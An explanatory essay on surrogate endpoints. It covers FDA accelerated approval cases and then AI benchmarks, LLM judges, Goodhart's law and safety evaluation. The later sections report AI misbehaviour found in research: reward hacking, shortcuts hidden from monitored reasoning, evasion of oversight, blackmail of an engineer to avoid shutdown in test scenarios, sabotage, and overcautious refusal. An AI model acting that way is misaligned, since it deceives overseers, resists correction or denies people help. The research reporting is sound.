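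In October 2026 the agency launched a broader effort, the Rare Disease Framework Initiative. FDA (2026) says the initiative will consider "the evidence that can be realistically generated in small patient populations" and promises more consistent and predictable decisions. The initiative began with a white paper and a public meeting, so it has not yet changed what companies must prove.

### Two decisions on Hunter syndrome

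The FDA's recent decisions on rare diseases have been hard to predict. Boys with Hunter syndrome lack an enzyme that breaks down large sugar molecules. One of these molecules, heparan sulfate, builds up in the brain. Boys with the severe form lose mental abilities in early childhood. About 500 Americans have the disease.

Regenxbio developed a gene therapy, RGX-121, and applied for accelerated approval because it lowered heparan sulfate in 13 patients. The FDA rejected it in February 2026. Fierce Biotech's *FDA details rationale for rejecting rare disease gene therapy from Regenxbio* describes the agency's letter, which objected that:

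- Regenxbio had not reliably shown that all 13 boys had the severe form of the disease.
- The untreated boys used for comparison differed from them in age and mental ability.
- The company had measured one component of heparan sulfate, and its target level had no scientific consensus behind it.

Joseph Muenzer, a specialist in the disease who advises both Regenxbio and a competitor, Denali Therapeutics, called the last objection a red herring because laboratories always measure heparan sulfate through its components. A group of experts had also endorsed heparan sulfate as a surrogate for accelerated approval in 2024. The first two objections are stronger. If some of the boys had the mild form, they could keep their abilities even if the therapy did nothing.

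Less than seven weeks later, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Denali's enzyme therapy, Avlayah, because it lowered heparan sulfate. Denali's trial also had no control group, but it included 47 children. Their heparan sulfate fell by an average of 91 percent, and in 93 percent of them it fell below the upper limit of normal, according to PharmTech's *Denali's Avlayah Approved as First Agent for Hunter Syndrome Neurologic Symptoms* (2026). Denali was also running a randomized trial.

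Better data could justify the different outcomes. But the FDA's biologics center had questioned whether the biomarker was suitable at all, while its drug center found it reasonably likely to predict benefit. The council Congress created in 2022 is supposed to prevent such inconsistency.

In June 2026 the FDA reversed its position on Regenxbio's gene therapy RGX-121. The company said the agency now considered the existing data sufficient for a new application and no longer suggested a possible placebo-controlled trial, according to *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (Gardner, 2026). Two months later, investigators found masses on the spines of five treated patients, and the FDA halted testing, according to *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026). The patients had no symptoms and the investigators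 thought the masses were probably benign, according to *FDA clinical hold on REGENXBIO's RGX-121 for MPS II* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of a company filing. Regenxbio no longer expects to reapply soon.

The agency had rejected the therapy in February for other reasons, so the masses do not show that the rejection was right. But they do show a limit of the dispute over heparan sulfate, because measuring it cannot detect a growth on the spine, however well it predicts mental decline.

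Families of boys with the disease had reason to be angry about the reversals. An advocate for rare disease patients told the Senate in February 2026 that the FDA had rejected 23 new rare disease treatments since the start of 2025, many of them submitted for accelerated approval. She also said the number of advisory committees fell 65 percent from 2024 to 2025. Outside advisers could have debated the RGX-121 biomarker in public before the decision, though they could not have settled whether the treatment worked.

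### The rejection of ivonescimab

The FDA was stricter about survival evidence in November 2026, when it rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Akeso and Summit Therapeutics. In the HARMONi trial, patients whose cancer had progressed on a targeted drug received chemotherapy with or without ivonescimab. Adding ivonescimab delayed progression or death by more than two months, according to *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026). The FDA decided that this benefit alone did not outweigh the risks.

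Patients on ivonescimab also tended to live longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. After longer follow-up, Summit found a hazard ratio for death of 0.76, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026). The FDA would not rely on that analysis because Summit had not planned it in advance. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer drugs* (2026) said the agency had warned that approval would require a significant survival gain.

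HARMONi was poorly suited to meet that demand. If the true hazard ratio is 0.76, researchers need about 416 deaths for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, and the trial had only about 440 patients. So the drug may lengthen life even though the trial failed to prove it. At a steady death rate, a ratio of 0.76 would raise median survival from 14 months to more than 18, so refusing patients a drug with that effect would deny them a substantial benefit. But an analysis chosen after the planned one has failed is weak evidence, and the company could have run a larger trial.

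The result may not apply to other patients. In a separate lung cancer trial, people given ivonescimab lived longer than those given Keytruda, as Gardner reported in *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* (2026). About two weeks after the rejection, Summit announced that in a third trial, of 603 patients, median progression-free survival was 10.4 months with ivonescimab and 6.4 months with Keytruda, both given with chemotherapy. The early survival results were not yet significant, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026). One rejection doesn't establish a new rule, since the FDA used progression-free survival as the main endpoint for about a third of its cancer approvals from 2021 to 2025. How it handles the third trial will show more clearly whether it now generally expects survival data.

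### Turnover at the FDA

Changes in leadership explain some of this inconsistency. Marty Makary resigned as FDA commissioner in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas ran the agency temporarily from May. Under Diamantas, the agency reconsidered several rejections from Makary's time that appeared to contradict earlier agreements with companies. In November, the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job. Sara Brenner then became acting commissioner, the third person to lead the FDA that year (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

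Several FDA commissioners can come and go during a confirmatory trial. A company that agrees on a surrogate with one set of officials and applies for approval under another can't be sure the agreement will hold. Draft guidance is especially vulnerable to changes in leadership, and much of the policy on starting confirmatory trials early and on individualized therapies began as drafts.

The turnover also affected the most direct test of surrogates the FDA has announced. In October 2025 Tidmarsh said the agency would review past accelerated approvals, in cancer and other diseases, and compare surrogates with clinical outcomes. By February 2026 the drug center had a different acting director, and it is unclear whether the review went ahead. Because the FDA has detailed patient records, such a review could show which surrogates should stay in use.

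Kaltenboeck and colleagues want the FDA to do something similar after every failed confirmatory trial by publishing a report on why the surrogate did not predict a benefit. They note that Congress would probably have to change the law first, because the agency must keep much of the information from companies' trials confidential. Companies would object to competitors seeing it, but patients took part in those trials, and a report on one failed surrogate could spare other patients from testing drugs that rely on the same surrogate.

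### Tying price to confirmation

The act did not change what companies can charge. Several proposals would make them accept a lower price until they confirm a benefit, either through rebates to insurers or by limiting the price to roughly the cost of making the drug. Companies would then have a financial reason to finish their trials quickly.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe several objections. A company can raise its list price to make up for a rebate. A company that runs its trial in good faith and finds no benefit would also lose money, though insurers have little reason to pay full price for a drug that doesn't work. The most serious is that small companies rely on early sales to fund the trial, so a price near manufacturing cost could leave them unable to produce the evidence that would let them charge more.

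Kaltenboeck and colleagues prefer to tie the price to the benefit patients can expect. The drug in the earlier example has a 30 percent chance of extending life by half a year and a 70 percent chance of shortening it by a tenth of a year, so its expected benefit is 0.08 life years. At $150,000 per life year, it would be worth $12,000 per patient before confirmation and $75,000 if the half-year gain is confirmed.

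This gives a company with a good drug a strong reason to hurry, and patients still get early access. But if the company estimates the chance of success at 60 percent instead of 30, the starting price rises from $12,000 to $39,000, and nobody can prove which estimate is right. Medicare and Medicaid rules also penalize companies for raising prices quickly, so Congress would have to change those rules before a drug could start at a low price and move to a high one.

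Insurers could instead pay the full price and get money back for patients who don't benefit. These contracts are hard to enforce if a company goes bankrupt, and insurers have to track patients for years, even those who change plans. The contracts also work poorly for a drug that delays death or disability, because no one can tell from a single patient whether the drug caused the delay. Paying a lower price at first is simpler, but it has to leave small companies enough money to run the trial.

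### Approvals that expire

Another proposal is to let accelerated approvals expire on a fixed date unless the company has confirmed a benefit. At present, a company can keep selling its drug until the FDA acts to remove it. With an expiry date, the company would have to produce evidence or ask for more time. Sarepta's trial of Exondys 51 was due in 2020, so an expiry date one year later would have forced a decision in 2021.

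A five-year limit could also end the approvals of effective drugs. At the end of 2024, 23 of the 110 pending accelerated approvals were at least five years old. The limit would have ended all 23 unless the FDA granted extensions, whether the trial was late because the company had neglected it or because the disease progressed slowly. For genetic diseases, the FDA has typically given companies more than eight years to finish their trials.

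A single time limit for all drugs would therefore be a mistake. An expiry date tied to each trial's agreed completion date would be fairer, provided the FDA could extend it when a company had a good reason. Patients would press for extensions, and the agency might grant them as readily as it now revises deadlines. It should at least have to publish its reasons for each extension, which it does not routinely do when it revises deadlines.

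## Can an AI benchmark be validated like a surrogate endpoint?

AI companies also use cheap measurements in place of outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. To find out whether a change to its chatbot will help users, a company usually begins by scoring the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions. Several researchers treat this score as a surrogate endpoint and use methods from drug trials to determine when companies can rely on it. These methods work best for ordinary product quality, because companies can measure the real outcome many times.

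### Benchmarks, AI judges and randomized product tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA, for example, has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs answer only 65 percent of them correctly. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a high score shows that a model can answer questions of this kind, but not that it has a general ability to reason. They write that people often treat benchmark scores as a proxy for how useful a model is in practice, without enough evidence that the two are related.

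Most of what a chatbot writes is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer, so companies often use an AI judge, a language model that grades the chatbot's answers. A judge can grade thousands of answers for a few dollars, but it may favor long answers or answers it wrote itself.

A randomized product test, or A/B test, measures the outcome itself. Much as in a randomized drug trial, the company randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares the results. These tests take time and need many users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a program at Meta in which each test takes seven days and developers have more versions to compare than they can test.

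### Treating each product change as a trial

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a company can release a change based on test scores, without a randomized product test. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the trial-level association that statisticians use for drugs. His running example is an AI agent that answers customers' support questions:

| In drug research | In an AI product | In the support example |
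|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to the system | New instructions for the agent |
| Surrogate | Score on an offline test | Share of sample replies that a judge marks correct |
| Clinical endpoint | Outcome for users | Share of customers whose problem is solved without a human agent or a repeat contact within seven days |
| Trial | One past change with both effects measured | One earlier set of instructions, scored offline and tested on customers |

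Companies usually validate a judge by checking whether it agrees with human graders. But agreement on individual answers can't show whether changes that raise the score also help users. Suppose four changes each raised the support agent's score by 2 points, but two increased the share of problems solved by 1 percentage point and two reduced it by the same amount. Even if the judge graded every reply correctly, the score wouldn't help the company choose among the four changes.

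If past changes show a strong enough relationship, the company can use the score to decide whether to release a change, drop it or test it on users. In Schultzberg's example, the trial-level R² is 0.6. The company releases a change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points and drops it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. The upper cutoff is a surrogate threshold effect. A change that raises the score by exactly that amount has a 10 percent chance of not helping customers, and a larger gain lowers that chance.

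Even with an R² of 0.6, the company can use this rule to decide on only about 20 percent of changes and still has to test the rest. That share would be about 3 percent if R² were 0.3 and about 43 percent if it were 0.9.

### Errors in the relationship

Companies measure both effects imprecisely, which can make a good surrogate look poor. In the support example, the true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24 in the company's records. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error.

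A biased judge is harder to correct. Suppose the judge approves 90 percent of the old version's good replies but only 87 percent of the new version's, perhaps because their style is different. It also wrongly approves 5 percent of bad replies from both. If 63 percent of the old replies and 65 percent of the new ones are good, the judge's score falls by 0.25 points even though the share of good replies has risen by 2 points. Having the judge grade more replies would make the company more confident in the wrong answer. People have to grade replies from both versions to find the bias.

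The company also has to compare similar kinds of change. Schultzberg simulated two groups of changes. The R² was 0.72 for those resembling edits to a system's instructions and 0.02 for those resembling a replacement of the model. Combining the groups gave an R² of 0.27, which was not accurate for either group. When he applied a rule based on the combined data to the second group, 10.6 percent of the releases failed to help users, exceeding the target of at most 5 percent.

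The same mistake can make benchmarks look better validated than they are. More capable models tend to get both higher scores and better user ratings, so the two will correlate across very different models. That correlation doesn't show that a small gain in score after a minor change will help users.

When a company releases changes on scores alone, it also stops measuring their outcomes. Schultzberg simulated a company whose developers began making changes that raised the score without helping users. About 31 percent of its releases then failed to help, compared with a promised maximum of 10 percent. The company still ran randomized tests on changes with middling scores, but monitoring those tests revealed the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations. When the company also tested a random 40 percent of the changes it would otherwise have released on scores alone, it detected the problem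 in 96 percent.

Schultzberg therefore sets two conditions for releasing a change without a randomized test. The score must have predicted how comparable changes affected users, and the company must keep checking that it still does.

### Two sets of real experiments

Schultzberg also tried his method on 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. The R² was 0.023. A headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to pass, so the rule required a randomized test for every change.

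That result is weak evidence about AI judges in general, because a less clear headline may attract more readers by hiding the point of the article. But it does show that the rule can prevent the release of changes when the score has little predictive value.

Li and colleagues had more success at Meta. They trained a model to predict whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours, and used it to score each version of the assistant on the same 4,832 examples. They then used earlier randomized tests to convert differences in this score into predicted changes in user engagement over seven days.

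With the conversion fixed, they applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were correct with the share of real effects that the method found. The converted score had an F1 of 81 percent, compared with 34 percent for the raw score. The raw score also predicted a significant effect in the wrong direction 31 times, while the converted score never did.

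This is good evidence that a company can improve a proxy by calibrating it against real outcomes. But the predictions were most accurate when the two versions used models of different capability, so easy comparisons may account for part of the success. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since a user may return because the assistant failed to solve the problem the first time. Li and colleagues recommend using the score to choose which versions to test but still base release decisions on randomized experiments.

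### Correcting a cheap judge with expensive labels

A company without a long record of past tests can instead pay for a limited number of better measurements. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adapt the surrogate index to do this. They start with a small sample of answers that have both a cheap judge's score, S, and an expensive label, Y, such as an expert's grade. From these they fit a curve, f, that predicts the label from the score and, in the version they recommend, the length of the answer. They then apply the curve to all the answers and correct for its average error:

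estimated quality = average of f(S) over all answers + average of (Y − f(S)) over labeled answers

If the predictions average 0.80 and the labels are on average 0.06 lower than predicted, the estimate is 0.74.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts that people had written to chatbots. They compared five systems: a base model, an identical copy of it, a larger model, the base model with different instructions, and a deliberately unhelpful one. The cheap judge cost about one sixteenth as much as the expensive one.

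Using all the prompts and expensive labels for 5 percent of them, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99 percent of the time. This cost about one fourteenth as much as getting expensive labels for every prompt, excluding the cost of checking the calibration. Ranking accuracy averaged 94 percent across all the sample sizes and labeling rates tested.

Calibration improved the rankings only modestly, because the uncorrected scores already ranked 91 percent of pairs correctly. The comparison was also fairly easy, since five systems make only ten pairs and four of those included the deliberately bad one. Calibration improved the uncertainty estimates much more. The 95 percent confidence intervals from uncorrected scores never contained the true value, while those from corrected scores contained it about 95 percent of the time.

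The calibration can fail when researchers apply it to a new system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labeling another 50 to 200 answers from each system and checking whether the average of Y − f(S) is close to zero. The unhelpful system failed this check because the curve overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding experiment, a model that graded its own work also failed the check. When a system fails, researchers should recalibrate or decline to report a quality score.

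A system can pass the check and still have serious errors, because the judge may overrate some kinds of answer and underrate others by the same amount. The relationship between cheap scores and expensive labels can also change over time, so researchers have to repeat the check.

The study's main limitation is that its expensive labels came from GPT-5, a stronger AI model, rather than people. The study shows that one AI judge can cheaply predict another's grades. If both judges give high grades to confident but wrong advice, the calibrated score for that advice will still be too high.

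In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) develop a related method for using AI predictions in statistical studies. In one test, they estimated how a wine's price relates to its rating, using a language model to predict ratings from written reviews. They needed 20 to 24 percent fewer human ratings to reach the same precision as without the predictions. They needed 16 to 17 percent fewer labels in a study of toxic online comments. In a study of chest X-rays, they needed 6 to 8 percent fewer labels at three levels of precision but more at a fourth.

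These savings are much smaller than the fourteenfold reduction in cost, probably in part because a model's guess predicts a wine rating less well than one AI judge's grade predicts another's. In all three studies, a simpler method that did not recalibrate the predictions did worse than using the labels alone.

### Health benchmarks and people's decisions

An AI system can give good answers without helping the people who use it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reexamines a trial in which members of the public used language models for medical advice. The models identified the condition 95 percent of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors. People using the models identified it only 34 percent of the time, no better than people without access to one.

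Raman and colleagues divided the 61-point drop into steps:

| Situation | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| Models answer complete questions written by doctors | 95% |
| Models answer single questions written by patients | 83% |
| Models answer patients over several messages | 64% |
| People make the final decision with a model's help | 34% |

They call the assumptions behind the first 31 points "task" assumptions, because researchers can test them with records of conversations. A better benchmark could include patients' own questions and longer exchanges. They attribute the remaining 30 points to "outcome" assumptions, such as that people will follow good advice. Researchers can check those only by observing what people do.

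The split is approximate. It comes from one trial, and the last 30 points are what remained after the other steps, so they may include problems that a more realistic benchmark would catch. But the basic distinction is sound, because a record of the advice alone can't show whether a patient followed it or got better.

Raman and colleagues also cite a study of health workers who tested patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers thought more highly of notes written with a language model's help, but the model did not help them choose the right patients to test, so their opinion of the notes was a poor surrogate for better care.

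### Chains of proxies in safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks have an even weaker connection to outcomes. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative:

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Test only known, predefined risks | 170 (81%) |
| Rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates | 166 (79%) |
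| Use single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 (68%) |
| Base definitions or measures on an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| Distinguish between levels of severity | 36 (17%) |

Yu and colleagues criticize what they call a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers turn a broad idea such as safety into a set of test prompts, then reduce the model's responses to a number. A model that refuses more harmful requests in a test may cause less harm in use, but the size of the reduction is unknown. They point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

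They suggest at least accounting for how often people make each kind of request. One model refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity, but real users made the second kind almost three times as often. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of that kind of request gives about 1 harmful response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity.

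This adjustment makes the score more informative, but the score still counts responses instead of injuries. One response about self-harm might contribute to a death, while many toxic responses might have no lasting effect. To learn how many people are harmed at a given failure rate, researchers would have to compare benchmark results with what happened to users, and few safety benchmarks include that comparison.

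### When the outcome is too rare to observe

Validation takes many observed outcomes. In Schultzberg's simulations, a company wanted no more than 5 percent of its releases to be mistakes, and it set its rule using past changes, each of which needed its own randomized test. It missed the target 20 percent of the time with 100 past changes and 6 percent of the time with 400.

A large technology company can meet this requirement for product quality, and in this respect it can test its proxies more thoroughly than drug regulators can. Li and colleagues had 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, while researchers validating a cancer surrogate may have only ten or twenty trials.

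Rare harms take far more data to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a change doubles the rate. By the formula used for drug trials, researchers would need about 65 cases to detect the increase reliably, which means about 4.4 million conversations. A hundred such comparisons would take more than 400 million. A company with a billion users might manage this if it could recognize the harm, though it would be exposing some users to more danger. If the harm occurred once in 100 million conversations, a single comparison would take more than 4 billion.

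There may be no cases of a catastrophe such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon that kills thousands of people. The observed effect of every past change on that outcome would then be zero. With no variation to explain, researchers could not calculate an R², however many models they had tested. They also could not ethically wait for enough catastrophes to validate the score.

Researchers can still measure something closer to the harm than a benchmark score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare their performance. Such a trial could test whether a model helps beginners complete laboratory tasks relevant to a weapon, which an exam-style benchmark can't show. But according to the guidelines, researchers may choose a measure because it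 is easy to score, even if it misses the ability they care about. Success at a laboratory task is also a surrogate, and without a set of past attacks, researchers can't check how well it predicts a real one.

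## What happens when AI developers optimize a proxy for safety?

Researchers who validate a benchmark learn how well it predicts outcomes for the systems they studied. Once developers start choosing or training models to score well on it, the score can rise without any gain in safety. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed a similar one in monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, recounts his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. In 2026 Google and Anthropic each described a case in which a safety measurement improved more than the model did.

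### How the link to safety breaks

Measuring a finished model's safety score without acting on it doesn't change the relationship between the score and safety. But if a developer trains several versions and releases the one with the best score, or trains a model specifically to raise the score, that relationship can break. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens.

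The simplest way a proxy can fail is called regressional Goodhart. A version of a model can score well on a safety test because it is safer or because random error raised its score, so a developer who picks the top scorer is partly selecting for luck. Suppose the test's random error varies as much as true safety does, and a company picks the best of 20 versions. On average, the winner's score will be 2.6 units above the mean, where a unit is the standard deviation of true safety, but its true safety will be only 1.3 units above. The selection still improves safety, and a company that knows how noisy the test is can correct the inflated estimate, in this case by halving the winner's lead over the mean score.

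That correction fails if the test is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose one version in 100 exploits a flaw in the test and outscores every version that doesn't. If the company picks the best of 20 versions, the chance that the winner exploits the flaw is 18 percent. If it picks the best of 500, the chance is 99 percent, so testing more versions makes the choice less trustworthy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimization is useless and "strong" when it does harm, as it would here if the versions that exploit the flaw were also much less safe.

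In the extremal variant, selection pushes the score beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse a larger share of dangerous requests may well be safer. But a chatbot that refused almost everything would also refuse to tell a parent how to help a poisoned child.

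The causal variant arises when someone changes the system instead of choosing among versions of it. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measurement without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes another case. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. If an automated grader learns this pattern, a model trained to get high scores from it can learn to write longer answers that are no more informative. Drugs that raised HDL cholesterol without the expected benefit failed in much the same way.

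The adversarial variant requires someone with different goals who responds to the measurement, and that can be the developers themselves. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, writes that they often "teach to the test," which makes models hard to compare but doesn't make their scores meaningless. Drug companies have similar incentives, but testing an AI model might change how it behaves, whereas measuring a tumor doesn't change how it looks on a scan. The 2022 paper on reward models considered its models too weak to manipulate their graders and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

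All four problems get worse as developers put more effort into raising the score, and AI makes that effort easier. A human team might try 20 versions of a training method, but a group of AI agents can try many more. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The company acknowledged that success in such research is very hard to measure.

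### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of cheating. A common form of cheating is the "reward hack," in which a model earns a high grade without doing the task as intended. For example, it might write code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),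 as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the suspicious features, it took 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, which is the same pattern as the surrogate paradox.

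Google also did a comparison run that hid the model's reasoning from the grader. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty very probably caused the drop in the other run. The penalty did not necessarily cause the increase in shortcuts, because training a model to satisfy a grader can produce more of them anyway. The run was also small and not part of any model Google released.

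The result fits the causal variant, because training changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Training rewarded reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts, so such reasoning became more common. This could happen without the model intending to hide anything. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers avoid deliberately penalizing it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, gives several reasons to expect it to become less useful, including indirect pressure from other stages of training, penalties for length, and larger models that rely less on written steps. In July 2025, about forty researchers from leading AI companies and elsewhere asked developers to measure how well people can monitor models' reasoning and to publish the results, according to the technology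 news site TNW (2026). OpenAI later released Astra, a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model tried to evade oversight.

### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic's Claude 4 models did badly on a test in which a model faces a fictional dilemma and can pursue its assigned goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI system behaved well. They measured how often the model misbehaved across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

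| Training data | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and the reasons for it | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, nearly three times as much | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, a small dataset | about 1% |

The most surprising success was the advice dataset, in which people described their own dilemmas and the model gave them thoughtful advice. The AI system itself never faced a temptation in these scenarios, yet the dataset worked as well as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests.

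Training on test-like scenarios did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did better on those audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on test-like scenarios risky, because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much. They saw the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

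The experiment supports teaching reasons, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of reasons from the effect of better examples. To build the advice dataset, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. When they skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The rewriting may have added better reasons or just made the answers more careful.

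The audits are also proxies, since an AI system conducts them and nobody knows how well they predict harm in real use. Their advantage was that the researchers had not trained on them, but it shrinks each time a developer uses audit results to choose a training method, because that favors methods that produce good audit results.

### Whether understanding the model is the remedy

Some researchers think the solution is to rely less on scores. Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that behavior is limited evidence of an AI system's intelligence, and that researchers should study the mechanisms behind the behavior. The same argument applies to safety. In a test, one model might refuse to blackmail an engineer because it has learned not to harm people, and another because it has learned to recognize the test. Both would get the same score, but only the first would be likely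 to behave well outside the test.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and in principle it could tell these two models apart. That would help most with situations nobody has tested, including those too dangerous to test. Understanding why a model misbehaves can also lead to a fix that works beyond the test. For example, Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had contained too few examples of the model acting on its own, so when it did, it fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. After they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. They based their explanation on training experiments, not on the model's internals.

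The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats are a reason for caution. They also had a convincing mechanism, and only a trial that counted deaths showed that they killed patients.

AI researchers have had a milder surprise of this kind when filtering training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing the examples that display a bad habit, the obvious way to keep a model from learning it, often works poorly. They studied three traits in a version of Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the "teacher," the AI model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher answer them removed the habit, but deleting the questions did not.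 The researchers still don't know which features of the examples carry the traits.

An internal signal can also fail as a proxy. If a developer finds a pattern of activity that accompanies deception and trains the model until the pattern disappears, the deception may continue without it, just as Google's model kept taking shortcuts it no longer mentioned. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping such signals out of training and using them only to check the result. Researchers can also test their tools by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether a team that hasn't been told of it can find it, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one.

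Interpretability is therefore a useful addition to outcome tests but a poor replacement for them. Researchers can use it to decide which failures to look for and to judge how far a test result is likely to apply beyond the test, but they still have to check its explanations against what the model does.

### Drug safeguards and their AI equivalents

Accelerated approval has several protections against a misleading surrogate. They often work slowly, but AI developers have only some of them:

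| Safeguard | Drugs with accelerated approval | Advanced AI models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome | How patients feel, function or survive | No agreed equivalent |
| Control group | Common in confirmatory trials | Common in experiments, rare for harm in real use |
| Deadline | Set for each confirmatory trial | None for proving a released model safe |
| Independent judge | The FDA | Outside testers and auditors, mostly by voluntary agreement |
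| Power of withdrawal | The FDA, after giving the company a chance to object | Mainly the company, with some government power in Europe |

AI companies generally decide for themselves what counts as dangerous. Google DeepMind, for example, has a framework under which it sets capability levels, checks whether a model has reached them and prepares protections in advance. These levels describe what a model could do, not how much harm follows. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and universities, called the existing approach to evaluation insufficient. Inadequate evaluations are also an obstacle to copying the FDA. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that governments approve advanced AI models before release, but says such a system would need better evaluations to be reliable.

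AI developers can make a closer control group than doctors can, because they can copy a model, change one part of its training and compare the two copies. Google did roughly this in its comparison run. But comparing two models in a laboratory doesn't show how much harm either would do once millions of people use it.

The FDA sets a completion date for a drug's confirmatory trial, but no AI developer has to show by a certain date that a model it has already released is safe.

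**Independent judge.** Google's safety report describes independent testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but Google still decides whether to release the model. AI companies have also agreed with the White House to voluntary audits. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but they can't switch to another regulator if they dislike its decisions. If AI companies choose their own auditors, an auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, so it will matter a lot whether auditors publish what they find.

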